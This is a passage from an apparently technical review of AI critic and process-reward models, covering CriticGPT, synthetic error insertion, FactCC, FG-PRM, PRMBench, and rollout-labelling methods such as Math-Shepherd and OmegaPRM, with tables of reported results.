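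In another experiment, contractors could edit CriticGPT's critiques. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer made-up bugs. Raters preferred them to critiques by unassisted people in 60.4% of comparisons, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. That difference is within the margin of error, so the overall preference rates barely reflect the drop in made-up bugs.

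A critic that flags nonexistent problems can also damage the labels it is supposed to improve. OpenAI reported that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about such problems.

### Bugs that nobody had noticed

The natural test set contains only bugs that a person had already caught, while a critic would be most useful for the ones people miss. One experiment used CriticGPT, without the search, to look for missed errors in ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not code, so they were also unlike CriticGPT's training data. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the "flawless"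 answers.

The gap suggests that CriticGPT found real errors that people had overlooked, but it does not show that a critique makes people four times as good at finding them. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these may have been worse than the "flawless" answers as a whole. The contractors had also read CriticGPT's critiques, and some may have believed incorrect ones. Comparing people's verdicts on the same answers, with and without critiques, against an independent standard would separate these effects.

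For competition programming, the researchers could use a set of tests to determine whether a program works. They gave contractors two solutions to a hard problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices.

This result counts against the assumption that critiques will always help people judge difficult work, but it is weaker evidence about the finished CriticGPT. The critic was an early version without the search, and it wrote one critique per solution. The solutions had taken far more computation, because the team had to sample ChatGPT many times to get working answers to such hard problems. McAleese and colleagues thought this imbalance probably caused the failure, but they did not test whether giving the critic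 more computation would fix it.

### What later critics have changed

Later work supports OpenAI's decision to train with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. They had 12,000 examples with human critiques and 48,000 with only the correct choice. The table shows average accuracy in choosing the better answer across seven benchmarks.

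| Training method | Examples used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitate the human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward correct choices and agreement with the human critiques | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Reward correct choices only | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Reward correct choices and coverage of points learned from the human critiques | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

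Imitating the critiques made the smaller model slightly worse and the larger one better. On the same 12,000 examples, both models did better when the human critiques helped determine the reward. The last two rows show that human critiques can still help when there are many more examples without them. In the last method, another language model turned the human critiques into lists of points a good critique should cover, so this gain did not come from human work alone. The benchmarks also measure choices between answers rather than the ability to find every bug in a program.

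Having a reference helps machine judges as well as human ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that even when models correctly chose between two answers, 20–30% of their critiques were flawed. They then tested ways of detecting flawed critiques on 49 examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of the critiques correctly when assessing them directly, and 92% when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is small, but the result fits OpenAI's experience that judging a critique is easier when somebody has already described the problem.

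In 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to bring models similar to CriticGPT into its labelling work. But by late 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) described CriticGPT as a model for simpler tasks that had not been suitable for deployment. CriticGPT had reviewed short, separate pieces of code, while the paper's new code reviewer, part of OpenAI's Codex coding system, can read a whole code repository and run the code.

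The newer team also took a position on how to balance missed bugs against false alarms, which the CriticGPT researchers had left open. They wanted a comment to appear only when its expected benefit was greater than its expected cost:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

Suppose reporting a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking any report takes 10, and a false report wastes another 20. A comment is then worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. In practice, the team accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs so that developers would trust its comments.

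This reviewer has been tested much more widely on natural errors than CriticGPT has. By October 2025, it was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of its comments on code written by Codex and 53% of its comments on code written by people. These figures are only a rough guide to accuracy, because an author can follow a bad suggestion or ignore a good one. They are also not evidence that training on inserted bugs works, because Trębacz and colleagues do not describe where the errors in the reviewer's training data came from.

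In a separate test on known bugs from OpenAI's own code, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in code written by Codex. This is another sign that success on human errors may not carry over fully to model errors, although bugs that people make by accident differ from bugs they insert on purpose. McAleese and colleagues had already proposed narrowing the gap by training models to insert the bugs, in the hope that these would be closer to the mistakes models usually make.

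## Do errors inserted by models or programs teach a model to find natural errors?

OpenAI's contractors inserted their bugs by hand. A program or a language model can insert errors far more cheaply, and the developer still knows where each one is. Evaluators trained on these errors become good at finding others of the same kind, but their gains on natural errors range from useful to none. Few studies have also trained a comparable evaluator on human-labelled natural errors, so it is often unclear whether the cheaper data can replace human-labelled data.

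### A precedent in summarisation

Researchers working on news summaries met this problem a few years before the first PRMs. Summarisation models often made claims that the article did not support, and nobody had a large set of labelled examples. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) therefore used rules to make the errors. Its program took sentences from news articles, paraphrased some by translating them into another language and back, and labelled both the originals and the paraphrases correct. It made incorrect versions by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing a "not", for example changing "Snow was predicted" to "Snow wasn't predicted".

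The program produced about a million examples, which Kryściński's team used to train a checker called FactCC. They tested whether it could find natural errors in 503 sentences that ten summarisation models had written and the team had labelled. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74%. This measure averages the accuracy on correct and incorrect sentences, so guessing gives 50%. The same base model scored about 52% when trained on either of two existing datasets that people had helped to write. Those datasets were for related tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so the result does not show that rule-made errors are better than human labels on summaries. The team had tried to collect such labels from crowdworkers, but the workers disagreed too often.

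The rules imitated the most common errors in real summaries. Most of the mistakes FactCC still made involved lapses of common sense, which people notice easily but which are hard to express as rules.

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) made the missing comparison with human labels. It used XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The summaries are loosely worded, and models trained on them often invent details. One synthetic dataset used FactCC's rules. The other used a paraphrasing model's tenth-best rewording of a summary, on the theory that low-ranked rewordings contain more realistic errors. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across three types of checker.

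| Training data | Examples | New synthetic errors of the same kind | Real XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-made errors | about 50,000 | 94–96% | 51–54% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 40,000 | 96–98% | 52–54% |
| Human-annotated summaries | 2,000 | – | 66–79% |

The checkers had almost perfectly learned the synthetic errors and were close to guessing on the real ones. More realistic paraphrases did not help.

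Human XSum labels were less useful than rule-made errors on a second news collection, CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries stay closer to the article's wording. The best checker trained on the human labels reached only 55.9% there, compared with 76.7% for the best one trained on rule-made errors. Both kinds of data worked when their errors resembled those in the test and failed otherwise. Within XSum, the human labels carried over well from one summarisation model to another.

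The 2,000 human-annotated examples had both natural errors and human labels, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Both synthetic methods also assume that the original summary is correct, but Goyal and Durrett cite an earlier estimate that about 75% of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported information. Some of the failure could therefore come from incorrect summaries being labelled as correct, rather than from unrealistic errors.

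### Six types of error in mathematics solutions

A language model can write errors that no simple rule would produce. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, started from correct solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems and inserted six types of error. A wrong step could:

- contradict the problem
- contradict an earlier step
- ignore an instruction
- contain a miscalculation
- misstate a real-world fact
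- include invented information that nobody could check.

A language model first judged whether a given step could contain a given type of error, since a purely numerical step, for example, has no real-world fact to misstate. Given the problem, the correct steps so far, instructions and two examples, Llama-3-70B then wrote a wrong next step. The researchers trained six PRMs, one for each error type, and combined their scores.

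They tested the resulting reward models with best-of-64 on solutions that Llama-3-70B wrote while trying to answer correctly. These solutions contain natural errors, but the test checks only the final answer. The table shows results for reward models built on Longformer, a small language model.

| Selection method | Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | 88% | 48% |
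| One PRM | Human step labels, 700 solutions per benchmark | 89% | 53% |
| One PRM | Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, 12,000 solutions | 91% | 54% |
| One PRM | Inserted errors, 12,000 solutions per benchmark | 89% | 54% |
| Six PRMs (FG-PRM) | The same inserted errors, sorted by type | 94% | 57% |

FG-PRM did best, but the fourth row is more informative about inserted errors. There, Li and colleagues trained a single PRM on the same data with plain correct-or-wrong labels, and it did about as well as the PRM trained on human labels and no better than the one trained on rollout labels. FG-PRM's advantage therefore came from sorting the errors by type and using six models, and sorting human-labelled errors the same way might have given a similar gain.

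The human-labelled PRM was also trained on far less data, with less than a seventeenth as many solutions per benchmark as the synthetic PRM and a tiny fraction of the number in PRM800K. Matching its performance with far more synthetic data is useful if synthetic data is cheap, but it is weak evidence of how the two compare in equal amounts. The differences in performance are also small. Each benchmark's test sample had 100 items, so three percentage points would be about three problems. Llama-3-70B wrote both the inserted errors and the test solutions, which may have made the two more alike than they would usually be.

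In a second test, on individual steps, five language-processing experts marked the errors in ChatGPT's solutions to MATH problems, with 50 solutions for each type of error. For steps that contradicted the problem, FG-PRM had an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.39 for the PRM trained on human labels. FG-PRM scored 0.49 on inserted errors of the same type, so it did no worse on natural ones. This is one of the more encouraging results for inserted errors, but an F1 of about 0.5 is low, and the PRM trained on human labels had never learned to tell the types of error apart.

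### EurusPRM's second stage

EurusPRM gives a before-and-after comparison, because its developers released the model at two stages of training. In the first stage, it learned only from labels on whole solutions. It has no separate output for step scores. Its score for a step is instead

β × log [π(step) / π_ref(step)],

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to the step's text, π_ref is the probability from a reference model, and β is a constant. For the second stage, the developers had Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B insert subtle errors into correct solutions. They trained the model further on the resulting step labels, mixed with more whole-solution labels.

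When Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on ProcessBench, the first had an average first-error F1 of 31.2 and the second 31.3. A PRM of similar size trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The second version was somewhat more likely to flag errors but not much better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones. It located more of the errors in all four parts of the benchmark but raised more false alarms in three of them. On the Olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, for instance, accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 21.9% to 23.1%, while accuracy on sound ones fell from 24.5% to 19.1%.

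Zhang and colleagues also tested solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. On these, average accuracy rose from 23.5% with the first version to 27.4% with the second. Nearly all of the gain came from the grade-school problems, where the test had only seven such solutions and the second version located one more error than the first.

The developers' own best-of-64 results were better, with the second stage raising average accuracy by about three points for each of three generators, although the developers had also changed how they combined the step scores. Without a version trained for equally long on natural errors, it is impossible to tell whether the inserted errors were at fault or whether this kind of model is hard to improve with step labels.

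### The right errors in the wrong places

One possible remedy is to copy the errors that models really make. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this under unusually favourable conditions in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They tested whether small models could correct their own mistakes, not whether a separate critic could find them. The tasks were four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku, where a program can check every step.

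The researchers trained models on correct solutions and studied the errors these models made. They then wrote rules that imitated these errors, such as forgetting to carry a digit. A fifth of the new training solutions contained between one and four inserted errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to produce this sentence and the correction, but not the error.

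For multiplication, the imitation was very close. The team collected 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 samples from the rules for each one. At least 95% of the natural errors turned up among the samples, digit for digit. The trained models nevertheless handled natural errors much worse than inserted ones:

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
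|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, Qwen2.5 corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. It sometimes wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong number.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to where the errors were placed. Their rules inserted errors at random points, including many steps that the model would have found easy. Natural errors occur at steps the model finds hard, so it is likely to get those steps wrong again when it checks them. Inserted errors can therefore look realistic but not occur where the model would make them.

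The same difficulty should be smaller for a separate critic, especially a stronger one, because it doesn't necessarily share the generator's weaknesses. It could still be serious when a developer trains the critic from the same base model as the generator, which is common. The models in the experiment had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might transfer what they learn more easily.

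### What an edit leaves behind

Inserting an error can also leave clues that an evaluator learns to use instead of checking the reasoning. Wu and colleagues briefly tried having language models write the errors, but these often looked implausible or came with a statement that they were mistakes. An evaluator trained on such data could do well by looking for odd sentences.

Differences in style can also reveal which steps are wrong. In FG-PRM's training data, the correct steps came from existing solutions and Llama-3-70B wrote the wrong ones. A PRM could reduce its training loss by recognising Llama's style without checking any mathematics, a possibility Li and colleagues did not test.

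The steps after an inserted error can also reveal it. Suppose a program changes the cost of Mia's two notebooks from 10 dollars to 15 and leaves the rest of the solution alone. The next line still adds 12 and 10, so any evaluator that reads the whole solution can find the edit from the mismatch, without working out what two notebooks cost. A model that had made the mistake itself would have added 12 and 15, and its later steps would have been consistent with the error. Training on solutions with such mismatches teaches a critic to look for contradictions, which many natural errors do not produce.

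An edit can also fail to create an error. If a model replaces a step with a different but valid one, the dataset labels a correct step as wrong.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) deals with the last two problems by working in formal logic. A program builds a chain of deductions, and a prover confirms each one. The program then picks a step and inserts an error that fits the rule used there, for example by applying "if A then B" backwards. For most types of error, the prover checks whether the new conclusion follows from the earlier steps, and the program discards the example if it does. For structural errors, such as a reversed rule, the program checks that the step breaks the rule's direction or the order of the argument. The prover then recomputes every later step from the false conclusion. Both chains then become ordinary prose with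 the same names and background, so that they differ as little as possible apart from the reasoning.

Errors made this way can be hard to find. On 100 of these chains, GPT-5 located the first wrong step in 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5%.

PRMs trained on the data improved at choosing among eight natural solutions to logic problems. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% with a Qwen model. However, the Qwen PRM scored only half a point higher than a version of Qwen adapted to mathematics. Chi and Wang did not compare their data with human-labelled logic solutions.

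They also tested the Llama PRM on ProcessBench, where both the subject and the errors were new to it. Average first-error F1 rose from 4.1 without training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000, which suggests that the PRM learned something general about whether a step follows from earlier ones. Two PRMs trained by Zhang and colleagues scored higher, with 28.9 for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and 56.5 for the one trained on PRM800K. Those PRMs had a stronger mathematical base model and mathematical training data, so the gap cannot be attributed to inserted errors alone. The method also depends on a fixed set of error templates, which may miss many of the ways models go wrong in open-ended reasoning.

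### Errors in formal mathematical statements

Checking code written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, is similar to critiquing other code. Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to translate the problem into Lean, and a translation can run without errors yet state a different problem. For example, 3 - 5 equals 0 in Lean if both numbers are treated as natural numbers. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find such mistranslations, name the type of error, point to the faulty code and correct it.

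The researchers began with 17,825 correct translations. Claude Sonnet 4 inserted errors from a list of 28 types, which the researchers drew up after reading roughly 2,000 faulty translations. They discarded code that did not compile, so that syntax errors could not reveal the answer. Claude then classified each remaining error again, and 52,521 examples passed this check.

The team tested the trained model on held-out inserted errors and on two sets of natural errors. The table compares the model's F1 for recognising a faulty translation before and after training. This is an ordinary F1 for a yes-or-no verdict, not the first-error F1 used in ProcessBench.

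| Test set | Errors | Untrained Qwen3-8B | FormalRx-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx-Test | inserted | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| ConsistencyCheck | natural | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| EPLA | natural | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Most of the fall from 0.88 to 0.60 comes from the different shares of faulty statements in the two test sets, rather than from a failure to find natural errors. About three quarters of the statements in FormalRx-Test are faulty, so a model that rejected everything would score about 0.86. Only about a third are faulty in ConsistencyCheck, where the same strategy would score about 0.50. The untrained model's score falls by a similar amount. The gain from training is a better measure of transfer to natural errors. It was 0.05 on inserted errors, 0.03 on one natural set and slightly negative on the other. A smaller version with 1.7 billion parameters gained more, improving from 0.50 to 0.59 on ConsistencyCheck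 and from 0.43 to 0.54 on EPLA.

On the inserted errors, training most improved accuracy in naming the type of error, from 17% to 64%. Accuracy in locating the error rose from 40% to 75%. Nobody knows how much of these gains carries over to natural errors, because neither natural test set records the type or location of the errors. Wang and colleagues call for broader tests on natural errors. They did not train a version on human-labelled mistranslations.

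### Why a test made of inserted errors can give a different ranking

The same differences affect tests. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *PRMBENCH* by having GPT-4o alter correct solutions from PRM800K. Its 6,216 solutions fall into nine categories. Eight each contain one kind of flaw, such as circular reasoning, a missing condition or a false statement made confidently, and the ninth contains different correct solutions to the same problem. Volunteers checked a tenth of the data and found over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable.

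The errors were not easy to find. People scored 83.8 on the benchmark's main measure, which combines F1 on correct steps with F1 on wrong ones. GPT-4o, which had written the errors, scored only 66.8.

The table shows these scores next to the first-error F1 that Zhang and colleagues measured for the same PRMs on ProcessBench. The scales differ, so only the order and the relative gaps are comparable.

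| PRM | PRMBench (inserted errors) | ProcessBench (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 61.1 | 36.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 26.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 |

The models rank in mostly the same order on inserted errors (PRMBench) as on natural ones (ProcessBench). The exception is the Math-Shepherd PRM, which is last on inserted errors but ahead of both RLHFlow models on natural ones. The gaps between models differ more. Skywork-PRM-7B almost ties with the smaller Qwen PRM on PRMBench but is 31 points behind it on ProcessBench. That near-tie is uncertain because another table in the PRMBench paper gives Skywork-PRM-7B a score of 36.2, which would put it last.

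If the higher score is right, the choice of categories explains much of the near-tie. PRMBench has roughly equal numbers of examples in eight of its categories, regardless of how often models make each kind of error. On the two that cover redundant and circular steps, Skywork-PRM-7B averaged 59.6 and the Qwen PRM 52.1. On the four that test whether statements are sound, the Qwen PRM led by 71.0 to 68.5. PRM800K's labellers would have given a redundant but correct step a 0, which most developers count as error-free, so a PRM trained on those labels loses points on PRMBench when it accepts redundant steps as it was trained to do.

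The scoring also differs, since PRMBench counts every step and ProcessBench counts only the first error, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of inserting errors. A cleaner test would use one measure to score the same PRMs on natural and inserted errors in solutions to the same problems.

Song and colleagues also compared how PRMBench and best-of-8 rank seven PRMs and found almost no relationship (a rank correlation of −0.05). But the best-of-8 averages all fell between 72.7% and 75.1%, so small chance differences could easily have changed their order.

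## How do rollout labels work, and why did they first seem to beat human labels?

Rollout labels replace a person's judgment of a step with repeated attempts to finish the solution from that point. In 2023 and 2024, two teams reported that PRMs trained on these labels chose correct final answers more often than one trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. The advantage was small where its size is known. The tests also measured nearly the same thing as the labels, which is the chance of reaching the right answer.

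### From continuations to a label

To label a step, a program gives the completer the problem and the solution up to and including that step. The completer then finishes the solution K times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the continuations differ and may end in different answers. The program compares each final answer aₖ with the reference answer a*. In the notation of Xie and colleagues, the two kinds of label are

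soft label = (1/K) Σₖ 1(aₖ = a*)

hard label = maxₖ 1(aₖ = a*)

where 1(aₖ = a*) is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. For the false notebook step in the pen-and-notebook problem, where two of eight continuations succeeded, the formulas give a soft label of 2/8 = 0.25 and a hard label of 1.

As Ding and colleagues point out, an imperfect completer can succeed after a bad step or fail after a good one. Some simple arithmetic shows how often this produces a false label. Suppose the completer has the same chance p of reaching the right answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The hard label is then 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ:

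| Chance of success per attempt | 4 continuations | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |

The program labels a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. It therefore accepts a wrong step when the completer corrects the error, and rejects a correct step when the rest of the problem is so hard that every continuation fails. If each continuation has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, a program that runs eight of them accepts 57% of such wrong steps and rejects 43% of such correct ones. Adding continuations saves more of the correct steps but also lets through more of the wrong ones.

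*GenPRM* (2025) reports that many steps with at least one successful continuation were wrong. To address this, it divides the share of successful continuations after a step by the share before it. In the pen-and-notebook problem, the share falls from 1.00 after the first step to 0.25 after the second, so the second step's ratio is 0.25. For a correct step in a hard problem, the share might be 0.25 both before and after, which gives a ratio of 1. The ratio can therefore distinguish two steps that have the same soft label.

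Soft labels are also imprecise when K is small. If the completer's true chance of success is 50%, the share of successes among eight continuations has a standard deviation of about 0.18. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples more continuations where the result is uncertain. It used about 20 per step when the estimated chance was between 40% and 60%, but only about seven when it was below 20% or above 80%. This gives a better estimate of the completer's chance of success, but does not make that chance a better measure of whether the step is correct.

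The two kinds of label err in different directions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, developed rollout labelling at Google at about the same time as the Math-Shepherd team, a separate group despite the shared surnames. They argued that soft labels are too low because the completer makes mistakes, while hard labels are too high because one lucky continuation is enough. This affects how a tester should combine step scores. On grade-school problems, with a PRM built on a Mistral model, the researchers got these accuracies in choosing final answers:

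| Training labels | Rank solutions by highest step score | Rank solutions by lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Hard | 78.1% | 79.2% |

Changing the combining rule moved the result by one to three points, as much as many of the reported differences between datasets. Wang and colleagues also found that scores for early steps were often unhelpful, probably because the outcome is harder to predict from the start of a solution.

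### Math-Shepherd

Math-Shepherd produced the first large public set of rollout labels in December 2023. It trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, then sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The completer was LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, which wrote eight continuations from each step. Math-Shepherd trained on hard labels, mainly for convenience, since a language model can learn the two labels as special words in its vocabulary.

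The resulting PRMs chose correct answers more often than majority voting did. When LLaMA2-70B wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the PRM chose a correct answer for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. With two other generators, the PRM's lead over majority voting was smaller, at 1.6 and 1.8 points.

The team also compared their data with PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset, using up to 256 LLaMA2-70B solutions per MATH problem. The PRM trained on rollout labels did better than the one trained on human labels. The result was striking because OpenAI's labels had been the standard for training PRMs, and the rollout labels had needed no human labellers.

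The team gave two explanations. First, GPT-4 had written the solutions in PRM800K, whereas the test solutions came from an open model the team had trained on MetaMATH, an expanded collection of mathematics problems. Second, their own dataset was four times as large. That ratio roughly fits if they counted whole solutions, about 440,000 against OpenAI's 100,000.

Under either explanation, the rollout labels could be less accurate than human ones and still work better. A large set of noisy labels on familiar kinds of solution could beat a smaller set of accurate labels on unfamiliar ones. The team said the effect of the noise was still unknown and left a full comparison of human and automatic labels to later work.

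### How accurate were Math-Shepherd's labels?

To check label quality, the team labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. Hard labels agreed with these human labels 86% of the time when the completer wrote four continuations. Two older automatic methods, which compare each step with the reference solution, agreed 61% to 76% of the time. With more than four continuations, hard labels became less accurate. The team attributed this to false positives, which fits the arithmetic above, because a completer that gets enough attempts at an easy problem will often recover from a mistake. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew.

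The 86% figure is encouraging, but it comes from a different setup than the one that produced the PRMs' training data. The completer in this check was LLaMA2-70B, ten times the size of the one that labelled the training data, and the team found that larger completers gave better labels. The training labels also used eight continuations, past the point where accuracy had started to fall. All 160 steps came from grade-school problems, while rollout labels beat PRM800K on competition problems, where a completer fails more often.

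The sample is also small, at 160 steps, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The result depends on how many of the steps were wrong. If 80% were correct, for example, a program that accepted every step would agree with people 80% of the time.

In another experiment, the team removed the problems under test from the completer's training data, and its labels then agreed much less with the human labels. The team concluded that a completer should learn the problems in advance. That is possible for a fixed training set with known answers, but the result suggests that labels would be worse on problems new to the completer.

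### OmegaPRM's search for the first error

Math-Shepherd's method is wasteful because it generates 80 continuations for a ten-step solution and discards them all after counting the right answers. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced this waste with OmegaPRM, introduced in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. Like Lightman and colleagues, they wanted to find only the first error, so they used a binary search.

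Suppose an eight-step solution has a wrong final answer. The program first has the completer continue from the midpoint, after step 4. Two of eight continuations succeed, so the program assumes the first four steps are sound and searches the second half. After step 6, four of eight succeed. After step 7, none do, so the program labels step 7 as the first error. This takes 3 × 8 = 24 continuations, compared with 64 for checking every step. For a solution with M steps, the number of checks grows with log M instead of M.

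The search relies on every check being right. Suppose the true error is in step 3, but the completer recovers from it once when continuing from step 4. The program then moves to the second half of the solution and never returns to step 3.

OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations. Each one is a new solution that shares its opening steps with the original, so together they form a tree. When a continuation ends in a wrong answer, the program can search it for an error too, without generating a new solution from the beginning. It chooses which continuation to search next partly by the value

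Q = 0.5^(1 − m) × 0.9^(length / 500),

where m is the share of successes from the point where the continuation starts and length is its number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A wrong continuation of 500 tokens scores 0.76 if it starts from a point with a 75% success rate, but 0.54 if the rate is 25%. The program thus prefers mistakes that the model could easily have avoided. This is an automatic counterpart to OpenAI's practice of showing labellers convincing wrong-answer solutions. A second term in the selection rule favours parts of the tree that the program has explored less.

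Luo and colleagues tried to limit both kinds of labelling error by filtering the problems. They had the model attempt each of 12,000 MATH problems 32 times and dropped those it always or never solved. A model that always succeeds is likely to recover from wrong steps, and one that never succeeds will make correct steps look wrong. The filter probably removed many bad labels, but it also left the hardest problems out of the training data. The final dataset had 1.5 million step labels. The search produced far more labels than checking every step would have with the same computation.

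### Small gains at 64 samples

Luo and colleagues tested PRMs trained on several datasets, using 64 solutions per test problem. They chose answers by weighted voting, which adds up the PRM's scores for all solutions with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly. MATH500 is the set of 500 test problems that OpenAI held out.

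| Selection method | MATH500, Gemini Pro | MATH500, Gemma 2 27B | GSM8K, Gemini Pro | GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 67.2 | 54.7 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| PRM, Math-Shepherd's data | 67.2 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 |
| PRM, Math-Shepherd's method on Gemini's solutions | 67.2 | 55.2 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| PRM, PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
| PRM, OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 92.2 |

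OmegaPRM did best in every column, but not by much. Its lead over PRM800K was 1.8 points with Gemini Pro on MATH500, or nine problems out of 500, and between 0.5 and 1.0 points in the other columns. The abstract emphasises that Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500, but majority voting alone accounts for 16.2 of those 18.4 points.

Math-Shepherd's win over human labels also does not recur in the table. The human-labelled PRM800K did better than Math-Shepherd's published data in three of the four columns, and better than the new data made with Math-Shepherd's method in all four. OmegaPRM's success is therefore not evidence that rollout labels in general beat human ones. Its advantage could come from how mistakes were chosen, how problems were filtered, the use of soft labels or the amount of data, and these effects cannot be separated using the table.

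Luo and colleagues tested soft labels separately by training PRMs on three kinds of target and measuring how accurately each PRM classified individual steps in solutions to MATH test problems. Soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy and hard labels 63.3%. A third method, which taught the PRM to prefer the better of two possible next steps, gave 64.2%. The paper describes the test set only as small and does not explain who or what labelled it. If the labels came from rollouts, the test would measure how well a PRM predicts rollouts rather than how well it recognises errors. But the Math-Shepherd team saw no substantial difference between PRMs trained on soft and hard labels, and Zhang and colleagues later got better results from hard labels once they had filtered out doubtful examples.

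Like the Math-Shepherd team, Luo and colleagues wrote that the effect of label noise was uncertain and called for a comprehensive comparison with human labels.

### Did GPT-4's solutions put PRM800K at a disadvantage?

If the Math-Shepherd team's first explanation is right, PRM800K did badly because of the source of its solutions rather than its human labels. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) similarly reports that PRM800K was "largely ineffective" for Google's PaLM 2. Even best-of-N exploited the weaknesses of a PRM trained on it, and the researchers suspected that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's. They switched to rollout labels on PaLM 2's own solutions, with 16 continuations per step.

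A mismatch can affect rollout-trained PRMs too. When the same researchers later trained PaLM 2 to revise its answers, their existing PRM, which had learned from the original model's solutions, did worse on the revised answers than an ORM trained on them. The Math-Shepherd team saw a similar result after using their PRM as the reward for training Mistral-7B. Before this training, the PRM was more accurate than majority voting at choosing answers to MATH problems (37.3% versus 35.1%), but afterwards it was less accurate (41.1% versus 42.3%). They thought the PRM was no longer strong enough for the improved generator, so the cause may have been its limited ability rather than unfamiliar solutions.

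A PRM can also learn incidental features of the generator's solutions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) compared two PRMs from the RLHFlow project that were trained on different models' solutions. Searches guided by the PRM trained on longer solutions used nearly twice as many tokens, which suggests that it had learned to favour longer solutions.

Other results make the mismatch look less serious. Wang and colleagues trained a PRM on solutions by the smaller version of PaLM 2 and used it to choose among grade-school solutions by two stronger models. With the larger PaLM 2, accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 89.4% for majority voting. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 89.1%, compared with 86.2%. Luo and colleagues reported that labels made with Math-Shepherd's method on Gemini's own solutions gave Gemini Pro no improvement over majority voting on MATH500. PRM800K gave a slight improvement, even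 though its solutions came from GPT-4. But OmegaPRM's labels, also made on Gemini's solutions, did better than both.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) repeated Math-Shepherd's method with solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and compared the new PRM with the published one. The table shows accuracy on MATH problems, averaged over tests with 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

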